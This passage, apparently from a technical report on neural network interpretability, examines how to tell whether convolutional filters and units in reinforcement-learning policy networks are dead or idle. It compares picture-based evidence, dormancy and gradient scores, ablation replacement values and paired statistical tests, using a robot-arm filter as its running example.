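Neither measure includes the bias, so neither can show that a filter is dead. Filter A is dead, but it has a clear pattern and larger weights than filter B. Its L1 norm is 1.1, compared with 0.4 for filter B. Its entropy is 0.69, about half the maximum of 1.39 for a 2 × 2 block, while filter B has an entropy of 0 because its weights are all equal.

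A filter can also have high entropy without being disordered. A filter with a single nonzero weight responds to one precise spot, but its power is spread evenly over all waves, as it would be for noise. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their measure misses such strongly localised features.

The table compares the filters of networks trained with and without domain randomisation, across both arms and all five starting points. It gives the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. A gap of 0.285, for example, means that the shares of filters below some cut-off differ by 28.5 percentage points.

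| Measure | Layer | Largest gap | Direction with domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 norm | First | 0.072 | Little change |
| L1 norm | Second | 0.285 | Larger weights |
| Spectral entropy | First | 0.251 | More spatial organisation |
| Spectral entropy | Second | 0.044 | Slightly more spatial organisation |

All four differences were statistically significant, but with so many filters even a gap of 0.044 can be significant. The two large gaps suggest that domain randomisation generally produced filters with larger weights or more organisation. The blank pictures in one Jaco network therefore don't seem to reflect a general tendency for domain randomisation to leave filters unused. However, these comparisons are between whole groups of filters, so they can't be used to judge the almost black filter.

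An Atari agent can play well even if its filters look irregular. *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* compared seven training algorithms. Two were evolutionary algorithms, which try random changes to the weights and favour those that raise the score. The networks trained with these two had irregular-looking first-layer filters, even when their scores were competitive with those of networks trained with the other algorithms.

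Irregular filters are a somewhat better warning sign in networks that learn from gradients, as the robot arms' networks did. In the game Venture, DQN and a policy-gradient algorithm called A2C often failed to learn, and their filters looked closer to random. But this pattern holds across whole networks, so it doesn't show that an irregular filter in a successful network is idle.

Small weights can also be misleading. In the gradient-trained Atari networks, first-layer filters typically had weaker weights for the three older frames than for the current frame, so a filter can be useful for processing the current frame even when three quarters of its weights look faint.

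### Working units with poor pictures

Some parts of a network give uninformative pictures even though they clearly affect its behaviour. Dai and colleagues also applied activation maximisation to the final outputs that control the arms, with the joint readings and the network's memory set to zero. The plainest pictures came from agents trained with domain randomisation but without joint readings. Yet Fetch agents in that condition reached 98% of their targets, so their outputs must have been controlling the arm.

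A more extreme example is a network that outputs a policy and a value estimate and learned to play CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. Activation maximisation produced recognisable pictures for its first layer, but only featureless clouds of colour for later ones. Changing the amount of random shifting, penalising extreme colours and retraining on more varied graphics made no noticeable difference. But the game images that most strongly activated one of the later layers showed that it had learned to detect coins, buzzsaws and the edges of boxes.

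One possible explanation is that the network relies on shortcuts, such as recognizing a coin by a small group of pixels that appears only on coins. This works well on screens from the game, but the search covers all possible images, and the same filter may respond to many that look nothing like a coin. If so, pictures made from networks that learn from visually simple scenes are especially likely to be poor, and the robot arms' scenes were also fairly simple.

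### How much a good picture shows

Even a clear picture may be a poor guide to what a unit does on real images. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) tested this in Inception-V1, a standard image classifier, using units in the last layer because each one recognises a known class, such as cats. If the cat unit's picture captures the features the network uses to recognise cats, feeding that picture to the network should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as a photograph of a cat does.

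They measured the similarity between these patterns of activity on a scale where 1 is the average for two photographs of the same class and 0 is the average for photographs of different classes. For about the first two thirds of the layers, the score was close to 0, so the network processed a cat picture from activation maximisation about as differently from a cat photograph as it would a photograph of an aeroplane. The score rose only in the last third.

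This result applies less directly to the almost black filter because that filter belongs to a policy rather than a classifier and is in the first layer, with no earlier filters between it and the image. The test also can't show that a picture is reliable, because a picture could activate the right units and still be misleading.

Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a classifier can alter it so that pictures of what its units prefer are misleading, while barely changing how it processes ordinary images.

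Geirhos and colleagues' mathematical argument is more relevant to a single filter. Suppose someone knows which inputs give a unit its highest and lowest outputs, and what those outputs are. For any other input, a guess halfway between the two outputs is wrong by at most half the range. They proved that, for neural networks in general, no other way of using this information can guarantee a smaller worst-case error.

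The same limit applies even to a weighted sum of two or more inputs, which a first-layer filter computes before its ReLU. Suppose a second filter has the same bias as filter B, 0.3, but weights of −0.37, −0.01, −0.01 and −0.01. Before the ReLU, both filters give 0.3 on a black patch and −0.1 on a white one, and a picture of the single patch each prefers would be black for both. If only the first pixel is white, filter B outputs 0.2 and the second filter outputs 0. The picture shows which patch each filter responds to most, but not that the second filter depends almost entirely on the first pixel.

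Geirhos and colleagues conclude that such pictures are useful for exploring a network but not for confirming a hypothesis about it, and that researchers should always combine them with real examples. One way is to run the agent, record a filter's output at every position, and display the image patches that gave the highest values.

*An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives examples from a Rainbow network that played Seaquest, a submarine game. The picture for one third-layer filter contained objects that blink from frame to frame. The patches were consistent with this, as the filter responded most when the submarine blinked to signal that its oxygen was about to run out. The picture for another filter in the same layer was hard to interpret, but its patches showed that it responded most when the submarine was near the surface.

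Patches from the robot's camera could also help explain the almost black picture. The filter's highest outputs should come from dark parts of the scene if it works like B, and from edges if it is an always-on edge detector. If it is silent on every recorded image, there will be no patches to display.

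## Evidence from recorded activity: how many units are quiet, and when

Recording a filter's output while the agent runs shows how the filter responds to images the agent receives, whereas activation maximisation may produce a picture unlike anything the agent ever receives. The researcher stores every unit's output and condenses it into one or two numbers per unit. How many units look quiet depends on which numbers and images the researcher chooses.

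### The dormancy score

Much of the research on quiet units in reinforcement learning uses the dormancy score that Sokar and colleagues introduced. For each of the H units in a layer, one averages the absolute value of its output over a batch of inputs. If these averages are a₁ to a_H, the score of unit i is

sᵢ = aᵢ / [(a₁ + a₂ + … + a_H)/H],

which is the unit's average divided by the layer's average. The unit is dormant if its score is at or below a threshold τ.

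In a layer of four units with average outputs of 0, 0.01, 0.5 and 1.49, the layer's average is 0.5.

| Average output | Score | Dormant at τ = 0 | Dormant at τ = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | No | Yes |
| 0.5 | 1 | No | No |
| 1.49 | 2.98 | No | No |

The scores in a layer average 1 under Sokar and colleagues' formula, so the scores of four units sum to 4, although the paper states that the scores in a layer sum to 1. If they did sum to 1, the average score in a layer of 512 units would be about 0.002, and a threshold of 0.025 would classify nearly the whole layer as dormant.

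Because the score is relative, a unit can become dormant without its own output changing. If the fourth unit's average rises from 1.49 to 49.49, the layer's average rises to 12.5 and the third unit's score falls from 1 to 0.04. The third unit's output is still 0.5, but the unit is now dormant at τ = 0.1, the threshold in most of Sokar and colleagues' later experiments. Conversely, if every output in the layer shrinks a hundredfold, no score changes. Only a score of exactly zero has the same meaning in every layer, which is that the unit was silent on the whole batch.

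A convolutional filter outputs a map, and the paper doesn't specify how to reduce the map to one number. The natural choice is to average over positions as well as images, but a threshold above zero can then classify filters that detect small objects as dormant. Suppose a first-layer Atari filter outputs 2 at the ball's position on every screen and 0 at the other 399 positions. Its average is 0.005. If the layer's average is 0.2, the filter's score is 0.025, so it is dormant at a threshold of 0.025 even though it detects the ball on every screen.

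Researchers often pool all layers into a single percentage. *Generalizing Consistency Policy to Visual RL with Prioritized Proximal Experience Regularization* (2024) defines it as the number of dormant units in all layers divided by the total number of units. If each filter counts as one unit, the fully connected layer contains 76% of the units in the Atari network of Mnih and colleagues. A pooled figure of 20% would be about 134 units in that network, and all of them could be in the fully connected layer.

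### Growth in value networks

Sokar and colleagues trained DQN on the Atari games DemonAttack and Asterix, with five runs per game, and found that the percentage of units with a score of exactly zero rose steadily during training. They found the same rise in other Atari games and in DrQ(ε), a value-based agent that learns from less data. It also appeared in SAC, which trains separate networks for the policy and the value estimate. The SAC networks controlled simulated bodies and were fully connected, with two hidden layers of 256 units, so this result is evidence about policy networks but not about filters.

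One possible cause is that the network's training targets keep moving. DQN adjusts its estimate Q(s, a) towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. A slightly older copy of the same network supplies that value, so the target changes as the network learns.

Sokar and colleagues tested this explanation on image classification, where they could control the targets directly. They trained a network with three convolutional layers and one hidden fully connected layer on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs. With fixed labels, the percentage of dormant units fell over 100 passes through the images. When they shuffled the labels every 20 passes, the percentage rose, with a sharp increase at each shuffle.

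An agent's images also change as its policy changes, so Sokar and colleagues trained agents on a fixed set of recorded play. Dormant units still accumulated, so changing images are not necessary for the effect. When they also replaced the moving targets with fixed random ones, the number of dormant units fell. Together with the CIFAR-10 result, this is good evidence that moving targets are a major cause in value networks. However, shuffling all the labels is a much more abrupt change than anything in ordinary DQN training, so the size of the effect in the classifier is weak evidence of its size in an agent.

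Dormancy also rose with the replay ratio, the number of weight updates per step of play, when Sokar and colleagues compared ratios of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2. Play was worse at higher ratios. A higher ratio also means more updates in total, so the comparison doesn't show whether reusing the data or training more was responsible. At a ratio of 1, cutting the learning rate to a quarter of its value reduced dormancy, but the percentage of dormant units stayed high.

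*Generalizing Consistency Policy to Visual RL with Prioritized Proximal Experience Regularization* goes further and says that a high dormant ratio in a policy network results in sluggish behaviour and lower returns. The correlation with the replay ratio can't establish that, because excessive training could cause both the dormancy and the poor play.

Wider networks don't avoid the problem. When Sokar and colleagues doubled and quadrupled the width of every DQN layer, the percentage of dormant units stayed about the same, so their number grew roughly in proportion to the width.

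Replacing the ReLU with a leaky ReLU, which kept 1% of each negative sum, reduced dormancy only slightly, so the ReLU isn't the whole explanation either. But a low score means something different for a leaky unit, because its weights still receive a training signal when its sum is negative. A sum of −1, for example, gives an output of −0.01, which may be small enough for the unit to count as dormant.

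### Whether the same units stay dormant

The percentage of dormant units could stay constant even if different units were dormant at different times. Sokar and colleagues therefore compared the currently dormant units in DQN's last hidden layer, which is fully connected, with those that had been dormant earlier. They used the overlap coefficient, which is the number of units in both sets divided by the size of the smaller set. The coefficient rose during training, and they concluded that dormant units tend to stay dormant.

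The overlap coefficient alone doesn't quite prove this. Suppose units 1 to 4 have all been dormant at some time, but only units 1 and 2 are dormant now. If the earlier set includes every unit that has ever been dormant, the overlap is 2/2 = 1, the highest possible value, even though units 3 and 4 are active again. A high value shows that few of the currently dormant units are newly dormant, but a separate count is needed to show how many have recovered. Sokar and colleagues also removed dormant units during training without hurting performance, which supports their conclusion more directly.

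### Policy networks trained with PPO

The robot arms learned with PPO, so results for PPO policies are more relevant to them than results for DQN. *No Representation, No Trust* (Moalla, Miele and colleagues, 2024) studies PPO agents on six Atari games and four simulated-body tasks, mostly with separate policy and value networks. It focuses on the policy network's last hidden layer, which is fully connected.

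They counted a ReLU unit as dead ("silent" in this report's terms) if it output zero on every input in a batch of recent play. A tanh unit counted as dead if the standard deviation of its output across the batch was below 0.001. This tests for constant units, which the dormancy score can miss.

After enough training, nearly all units in the policy's last hidden layer could die, and the policy then collapsed. If every unit in that layer outputs zero, the action probabilities depend only on the final layer's biases and are the same for every image. Moalla and colleagues saw performance collapse in three of the six Atari games and three of the four simulated-body tasks. In the Atari game Phoenix, the value network's last hidden layer still carried varied information when the policy collapsed, so the value network was not causing the failure.

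PPO normally makes several passes over each batch of play before collecting a new one. The collapse came earlier with more passes, but policies trained with fewer passes also collapsed if training went on long enough. More passes also mean more updates, as with a higher replay ratio in DQN.

PPO's limit on policy changes may not prevent such a collapse, because it applies to each image separately. Once the probability of an action on one image has moved far enough, PPO stops using that image to move it further. The limit works only if updates for other images leave that probability mostly unchanged. Suppose only one unit is still alive, and it outputs 1 on one image and 2 on another. Raising its outgoing weight to an action by 0.1 raises that action's score by 0.1 on the first image and 0.2 on the second. Updates for the first image can therefore keep changing the policy on the second image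 after the second has reached its limit. Moalla and colleagues found that probabilities moved furthest beyond the limit around the time of collapse.

These results show that dead units can also accumulate in policy networks, and that the consequences can be severe when almost all the units are dead. We can't infer from this what a few silent filters do in a policy that still works, such as the robot arm's.

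### Counts for convolutional layers

Layer-by-layer counts for filters are harder to find. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues, 2026) reports them for PPO agents playing Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels. The policy and value estimate shared one image encoder, so a live filter may serve either.

The Impala encoder has 15 convolutional layers in three groups of five. Each group starts with a single convolutional layer, followed by two residual blocks of two layers each. A residual block adds its input to the output of its two layers. The percentage of dormant units was particularly high in the residual blocks of the first group.

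The robot arm's network has only two convolutional layers and no residual blocks, so this result can't show how unusual several dead filters in its first layer would be.

Trumpp and colleagues also varied the image size from 48 by 48 to 112 by 112 pixels. In Impala, larger images led to more dormant units on easy levels but slightly fewer on hard levels, perhaps because a harder task uses more of the network. The percentage of dormant units on one task is therefore a poor guide to the percentage on another, even for the same network.

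Trumpp and colleagues suspect that the problem on easy levels starts in the layer after the convolutions, which receives every number in the final maps. With 64 filters in the last convolutional layer, that is 8 × 8 × 64 = 4,096 inputs for a 64-pixel image and 14 × 14 × 64 = 12,544 for a 112-pixel image. They suggest that such a large layer may disturb the gradients reaching the early filters. A variant called Impoola, which first averages each map into a single number so that the next layer always receives 64 inputs, had fewer dormant units and scored higher. However, this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the layer's size from the other effects of averaging.

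### Measuring gradients instead of activity

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning*, argue that activity is the wrong measure for modern networks, for three reasons:

- **Residual connections.** If a shortcut carries 1 and the block adds −0.9, the total is only 0.1, although the block has changed it greatly. If the block adds nothing, the total is 1, so a recording made after the addition would make an idle block look active.
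- **Other activation functions.** A low output from a leaky ReLU, for example, doesn't mean that training has stopped.
- **Normalisation.** A unit's value after normalisation depends on the rest of its layer, so it no longer reflects that unit alone.

The first objection could affect the counts for Impala, because the layers with particularly high percentages were inside residual blocks. Recordings from before and after the residual addition could give different results.

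Liu and colleagues propose a score called GraMa, which has the same form as the dormancy score but uses gradients. If gᵢ is the average size of the training error's gradient for unit i, then

Gᵢ = gᵢ / [(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_H)/H],

and the unit is inactive if Gᵢ is at or below a threshold.

The printed formula takes the gradient with respect to the unit's output, and this gradient can be nonzero even for a dead ReLU unit. For example, if the unit's outgoing weight is 2 and the next layer's error signal is 0.5, the gradient is 2 × 0.5 = 1, even though no small change in the unit's own weights can raise its output above zero. Liu and colleagues prove that, in an ordinary ReLU network, a unit with a dormancy score of zero also has a gradient score of zero. Their proof includes the slope of the ReLU, which is zero for such a unit, so the result requires the gradient with respect to the input sum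 or the incoming weights.

With that reading, the gradient score takes outgoing weights into account, unlike the dormancy score. Suppose a unit outputs 1 on one image in a hundred and 0 otherwise, and its outgoing weight is 20. In a layer whose other units are always on, with an average output of 1 and an outgoing weight of 1, its dormancy score is about 0.01. If the error signals are similar, its gradient score is about 0.01 × 20 = 0.2. At a threshold of 0.1, the unit is dormant by its dormancy score but not by its gradient score.

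A theorem in *Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) relates the dormancy score to a different gradient, that of the unit's output with respect to its inputs. For smooth activation functions and under some further assumptions, the score is zero exactly when this gradient is zero throughout the input domain and the output is zero for at least one input. The second condition is necessary because a unit that outputs 0.5 everywhere has a zero gradient but a nonzero dormancy score.

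Liu and colleagues compared the dormancy score with the gradient score in BRO-net, a network with residual connections and layer normalisation, while it learned to make a simulated dog walk. Selecting units by low activity missed many with low gradients and included many with high gradients. This shows only that the scores disagree, because Liu and colleagues define a unit's capacity to learn by its gradient. Their evidence that the gradient score is better is that agents performed better when units were reset according to it rather than the dormancy score. In a fully connected ReLU classifier, resets based on either score helped about equally.

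This supports using gradients to measure whether a unit can still learn, but a unit with a low gradient may still have a function. In PPO, the training signal for an action depends on how much better or worse the outcome was than the value estimate. A filter might determine the right action on images where the outcome always matches that estimate. Its gradient would be small, yet removing it could make the policy choose the wrong actions on those images.

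### What silence in a sample rules out

A filter that is silent on every recorded image may simply be rare. If it is on for a fraction p of images, the probability that n independent images all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest p that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

If a filter is silent on 1,000 independent images, we can be 95% confident that it is active on at most about 0.3% of images. With 64 images, the batch size that Sokar and colleagues used to score units in DQN, the bound rises to 4.6%.

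They also compared batches of 32, 64, 256 and 1,024 and found about the same percentage of dormant units. But they give τ = 0.1 as the threshold for these experiments, and at that threshold the result doesn't rule out units that are rarely active. A unit with rare, moderate outputs has a low average even in a large batch, so it would count as dormant at every batch size.

The bound applies to one filter chosen in advance. If someone records all 160 filters of the Atari network and wants 95% confidence about every silent one at once, the bound for 1,000 images rises to about 0.8%.

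A filter that is active on only 0.3% of images can still affect how a policy behaves. If it is active on a random 0.3% of steps, it will be active at least once in about 45% of 200-step episodes, and one changed action can alter the rest of an episode.

Successive frames are also far from independent. If a filter tends to be on throughout some episodes and off throughout others, a thousand frames from ten episodes may contain little more information than ten frames. Counting episodes rather than frames is then safer. A filter that is silent in ten independent episodes could still be on in as many as 26% of all episodes.

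If removing the robot arm's nearly black filter caused success to fall from 81% to 72%, the outcome changed in at least 9% of test episodes, and the filter must have been active at some point in each of them. So if 32 episodes were chosen at random from the original test and recorded, there would be less than a 5% chance that the recording showed no activity from the filter.

### Filters that wake when the images change

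The sampling bound applies only to images like those in the recording. Filter B from the earlier examples, with four weights of −0.1 and a bias of 0.3, is silent in a bright scene where every pixel is 0.8, however many images are recorded, because its sum is 0.3 − 0.32 = −0.02. If the light dims until every pixel is 0.6, the sum becomes 0.3 − 0.24 = 0.06 and the filter switches on.

There is little direct evidence on how many silent units in trained policies would respond to altered images. Moalla and colleagues, for example, measured activity on the policy's own recent play, so their counts don't distinguish these units from the rest. In Sokar and colleagues' experiments, the units that stayed dormant did so as the agent's play changed, which suggests that many are hard to activate. But the weights were also changing, and the images all came from the same game.

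A better test would keep the trained weights fixed, record each filter's activity on ordinary images, and then repeat the recording with one property of the scene changed. Dai and colleagues' altered scenes, such as those with dimmed light or a moved camera, would suit this well. For a policy trained with domain randomisation, the first recording should use randomised scenes.

### Dead features in sparse autoencoders

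Some recent counts of "dead features" in reinforcement learning refer to units in a sparse autoencoder, not in the agent itself. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to reproduce the activity of one layer of another network, using only a few of its own units at a time. Researchers call these units features and hope that each corresponds to something a person can recognise. A dead feature is one that never activates.

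DuPlessie (2026), in *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks' Effectiveness*, trained 24 DQNs on Ms. Pacman and a sparse autoencoder on a 512-unit fully connected layer of each. Each autoencoder had 2,048 features and kept only the 50 strongest on each image. Roughly 70–85% of the features never activated over 2,500 games.

The dead 70–85% are features of the autoencoder, not units of the DQN, which plays the same without the autoencoder. All 512 of the DQN's units could be active while most features are dead, for example if the layer's activity follows a few hundred recurring patterns.

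DuPlessie found that the best players tended to have a moderate number of live autoencoder features, and that a curve based on this number explained about a third of the variation in score across the 24 networks. This is a correlation with the autoencoder's feature count, so it doesn't show whether silent units in the DQN help or hurt.

DuPlessie acknowledges that even a large sample will overcount dead features, because some are only very rare, and argues that features this rare would be too sparse to interpret anyway. But a rare feature can still matter to the agent. One live feature was on for 0.56% of frames, so about 70% of batches of 64 independent frames would contain no frame where it was on. When it was on, it usually steered the DQN up and to the right, towards a power-up in the corner of the maze.

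## Ways of removing a filter, and what each one tests

A recording shows when a filter is active, but not whether the policy uses its output. Ablation tests this by overwriting the output and measuring what changes. The next layer still needs a number at every position of the filter's map, so "removing" a filter means replacing its output with other values. Two researchers who remove the same filter can get different results if they choose different values.

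### Choosing the replacement value

Zero is a common replacement value, and Dai and colleagues used it for their filters. But there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for a network, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out in a study of language models. A component's output is its average plus its deviation from that average on the current input. Zeroing the output removes both, while replacing it with its average removes only the deviation. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) draws this distinction for parts of language models.

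If filter C, the constant filter, has an outgoing weight of 1, zeroing it lowers the next layer's sum by about 0.5, while replacing its output with its average changes the sum by at most 0.03. If zeroing hurts performance but replacing with the average does not, the policy may have needed only a constant from the filter, which a bias could supply.

Dai and colleagues recognised this problem in the same network's recurrent layer. To test whether the arms used their memory, they held the layer's state constant at its average instead of at zero. They reasoned that zeros could give later layers unfamiliar inputs, and that the network might have learned to rely on a constant offset. The same reasoning applies to any filter whose output is rarely zero. The fall from 81% to 72% came from zeroing, so a missing offset could explain it.

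A filter's output is a map, so we can replace it with either a single average for the whole map or a separate average for each position. Suppose a first-layer Atari filter outputs 1 at the 20 positions along the top wall of the screen and 0 at the other 380, on every image. Its overall average is 0.05, and putting 0.05 everywhere would erase the wall. Averages for each position would reproduce the map exactly. Using these averages preserves fixed scenery, so it tests whether the policy needs anything from the filter that changes between images.

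The last common option, often called resampling, is to replace the filter's output with its output on another input, so each replacement map is one the filter really produces. The table gives the change in the filter's output under each option for filter C, the wall filter and a filter that outputs 1 everywhere on one image in a hundred and 0 on the rest.

| Replacement | Filter C | Wall filter | Rarely active filter |
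|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Falls by 0.47 to 0.53 | Falls by 1 along the wall | Falls by 1 on the rare images |
| Overall average | At most 0.03 | Falls by 0.95 along the wall, rises by 0.05 elsewhere | Falls by 0.99 on the rare images, rises by 0.01 on the others |
| Average at each position | At most 0.03 | None | Same as overall average |
| Output on a random other image | At most 0.06 | None | Usually falls by 1 on the rare images, rises by 1 on about 1% of the others |

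The last column shows that replacing a filter's output with its average isn't always safer than zeroing it. The rarely active filter outputs zero on 99% of images and never outputs its average, 0.01. Zeroing it therefore changes nothing on those images, but if later layers multiply its output by 20, using the average adds 0.2 to a sum on each of them, which could change close decisions.

Resampling replaces a filter's output with its output on another input, and the choice of that input determines what the test measures. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a policy with 15 convolutional layers that steers a mouse through mazes towards cheese. In one layer, 11 of the 128 channels seemed to track the cheese. They replaced these channels' outputs with outputs from other mazes, and checked whether the most likely action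 changed at the square where the mouse had to choose between the cheese and the top-right corner. It changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

The comparison is good evidence that the channels affect actions largely through the cheese's location. Mini and colleagues attribute the 11% to a weak influence of other features of the maze. Another possible cause is that the borrowed outputs conflicted with the rest of the network, which was still processing the original maze.

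### Lost information and misleading information

According to *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024), a replacement can do damage by deleting information about the current input or by inserting misleading information, which the paper calls spoofing. An activation map borrowed from another input does both if it places the cheese in the wrong corner. Li and Janson aim to measure a component's importance by the effect of deletion alone.

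They therefore search for the constant that does the least damage. If M(x) is the network's normal output on input x, and M(x, a) is its output with the component fixed at a, they choose the a that minimises

E[L(M(x, a), M(x))],

where L measures the difference between two outputs and E is the average over inputs. No replacement that is independent of the current input can do better on this measure. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, so its expected damage is an average of theirs, and an average can't be lower than its smallest member.

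Li and Janson compared ways of removing components from GPT-2-small, a small language model, using sentences that the model had to complete with the right name. For the median component, replacing the output with the best constant did 11% as much damage as zeroing it, 33% as much as replacing it with its average, and 18% as much as resampling it. Most of the component's apparent importance under the other three methods therefore came from the replacement value. The components were attention heads and whole processing blocks, which are much larger than one filter, so these percentages may not carry over to a convolutional policy.

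The best constant also depends on the inputs and the measure used to find it. A constant that preserves a policy's action scores on recorded frames may not give the highest success rate when the altered policy acts.

Zeroing a unit and replacing its activation with the average have more similar effects when that average is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the performance drops from the two methods in seven language models. In the five models with average activations very close to zero, the correlation between the two drops was at least 0.988. In GPT-2, where the averages often differed from zero, it was 0.541. For a near-inactive filter, the two tests should usually agree unless its outgoing weights are large or many small contributions add up.

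### One filter, a group, or everything else

Removing one filter at a time can miss a role that several filters share. Suppose two filters both output 1 when the target is on the left. A unit in the next layer adds their outputs and subtracts 0.5, and the arm turns left if the result exceeds 0.2. With both filters, the result is 1.5. Without either one of them, it is 0.5, so the arm still turns left. Only removing both stops the turn, so a researcher who tested each filter separately would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

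Testing every combination is impractical, because the 32 first-layer filters of the Atari network form 496 pairs and more than four billion possible groups. Removing one filter and then measuring the effect of also removing each of the others in turn takes far fewer tests. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) applies this idea to GPT-2-small, in which some components take over when others fail. Conditional removal ranked the components better than single removal did under all four replacement rules tested. When a rule involved random values, the experimenters used the same values in both conditions, so that a difference between random draws couldn't be mistaken for an effect.

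One can also remove units in groups. Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020), in *How Do You Act?*, did this in pole-balancing and pendulum swing-up policy networks whose fully connected layers had 400 and 300 units. They zeroed between 5% and 90% of a layer at a time, using a window that moved along the layer in steps of 10 units. The order of units in a fully connected layer has no meaning, so the groups were essentially arbitrary, and two units that can substitute for each other could easily fall in different windows.

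When removing units had little effect, Meyes and colleagues considered whether the units were spare capacity or whether other units carried the same information. Conditional removal could help distinguish these explanations. Once the other units that carry the same information are removed, removing a redundant unit would have a larger effect, while removing a spare unit would still have little effect.

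A test that disrupts a group of filters needs to control for the group's size. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) studied a convolutional recurrent policy for the box-pushing game Sokoban. It identified 59 channels that seemed to store planned moves and compared them with the other 37. Disrupting the 59 lowered the solve rate far more, but this could have been because more channels were disrupted. When the test was repeated with a random 37 of the 59, the drop was still about four times as large as for the other 37.

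They also zeroed channels more gently than usual, setting a channel's value from the previous step to zero and letting the network recompute its current value from the current image and the other channels. This erases what the channel has stored but keeps its response to the present scene, so it tests the channel's role in memory.

A keep-only test removes everything except a chosen group. Norton ran one on the first fully connected layer of Atari policies, keeping every unit with an average output above 0.01 and zeroing the rest. This removes all the quiet units at once, so they can't compensate for one another, though the active units could still compensate for them. Norton also ran the opposite test, zeroing only the units above 0.01.

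In *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024) ran keep-only tests at a finer scale. Their maze policy multiplies the outputs of two convolutions instead of using a ReLU, so they could split each output channel's computation into parts and keep only the strongest one or two. Such a test can show that a small set of parts is sufficient, but not that each discarded part was useless, since a different small set might also have been sufficient.

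Keep-only tests are especially sensitive to the replacement value because they replace everything except the kept components. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), a study of language models, compared zeros, averages and resampled values as replacements. When the components of interest were removed, the results for the three were within seven percentage points of one another. Keeping only those components preserved the original prediction in 33% of cases with zeros, 5% with averages and 3% with resampled values. Zeroing also removed components that pushed against the prediction, which made the kept components look more sufficient than they were.

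### Measuring the effect

The simplest measurement uses fixed frames. One runs the original and altered networks on the same recorded images and compares their action scores. For their maps of which image regions mattered, Dai and colleagues measured the straight-line distance between the two sets of scores, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. They also considered the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the action probabilities. If p₁ to pₙ are the original probabilities and q₁ to qₙ the altered ones, it is

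p₁ log(p₁/q₁) + … + pₙ log(pₙ/qₙ).

The resulting maps looked similar, but the two measures can disagree about a single filter. Suppose there are two actions and the first leads by 0.15.

| Effect of removal | Distance between scores | KL divergence | Highest-scoring action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores fall by 1 | 1.41 | 0 | Same |
| First score falls by 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.005 | Changes |

The larger change in scores does not affect behaviour, but a tiny change in probabilities reverses the choice. Counting the frames on which the chosen action changes, as Mini and colleagues did, is therefore more useful for a policy that always takes the highest-scoring action. For the Jaco arm, a frame could count as changed if any of the six joints gets a different speed.

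If the policy has a memory, using the recorded memory at every frame isolates the filter's immediate effect. Replaying the same images from the start of each episode with the filter removed also lets errors build up in memory.

Testing whether changed actions matter for the task requires a closed-loop test, usually measured by success rate or return, the total reward in an episode. Either measure can miss a real effect. For example, after Oozeer and colleagues knocked out their network's last convolutional layer, the mouse still solved the mazes but took more steps. Norton notes that moving up on every frame in the Atari game Freeway earns about 65% of the optimal score. If a policy does only that, you can't tell from its return whether its filters still detect the traffic.

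A time limit can turn a small delay into a failure. Dai and colleagues allowed 100 steps per episode in training but only 20 in testing, to avoid counting accidental successes. If an arm normally reached a target in 18 steps and needed 21 without the filter, the test would count that as a failure. Recording the number of steps and the final distance to the target would distinguish arms that are slow from arms that can't find the target.

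### Comparing the same starts

Dai and colleagues tested filter removal in the Jaco arm on 125 fixed targets. The success rate fell from 81% to 72%, or from about 101 targets to 90, a net loss of 11. Because both tests used the same targets, one can compare the outcomes target by target. The comparison depends on how many targets the arm lost and how many it gained, since those it reached both times or missed both times don't show which policy is better.

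If removal made no difference on average, each changed target would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like a coin toss. The exact version of McNemar's test calculates how often such tosses would give a split at least this uneven:

- With 11 lost and 0 gained, the probability is 2 × (1/2)¹¹, or about 0.001.
- With 25 lost and 14 gained, it is about 0.11. (A common approximation gives 0.08.)

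Both cases have the same success rates, but only the first is strong evidence of harm. An unpaired comparison of 101 out of 125 with 90 out of 125 gives a p-value of about 0.10. The published percentages don't show which case occurred.

These probabilities treat the targets as independent, but neighbouring targets in a grid probably tend to succeed or fail together, so the real evidence is somewhat weaker. The test also assumes that the runs differ systematically only in the filter. The arm should therefore start in the same position both times, and if the test adds random noise to the images, both runs should use the same noise. Running the unaltered policy twice helps check this assumption. If those two runs give identical results, any change after removal must come from the removal, even if as many targets are gained as lost. The statistical test is then needed only to judge whether the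 net loss would extend to other targets.

Small tests can detect only large effects. If removing a filter produces no gains, six losses are needed to bring the p-value below 0.05, since five give 0.06. On 125 targets, a net loss of less than about five percentage points can't reach significance. Oozeer and colleagues used the same 20 mazes for every ablation, which makes the comparisons fair, but six losses would be 30% of the mazes. Even if removal changes none of 125 independent starts, it could still change the outcome of up to 2.4% of starts, at 95% confidence.

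### Testing many filters

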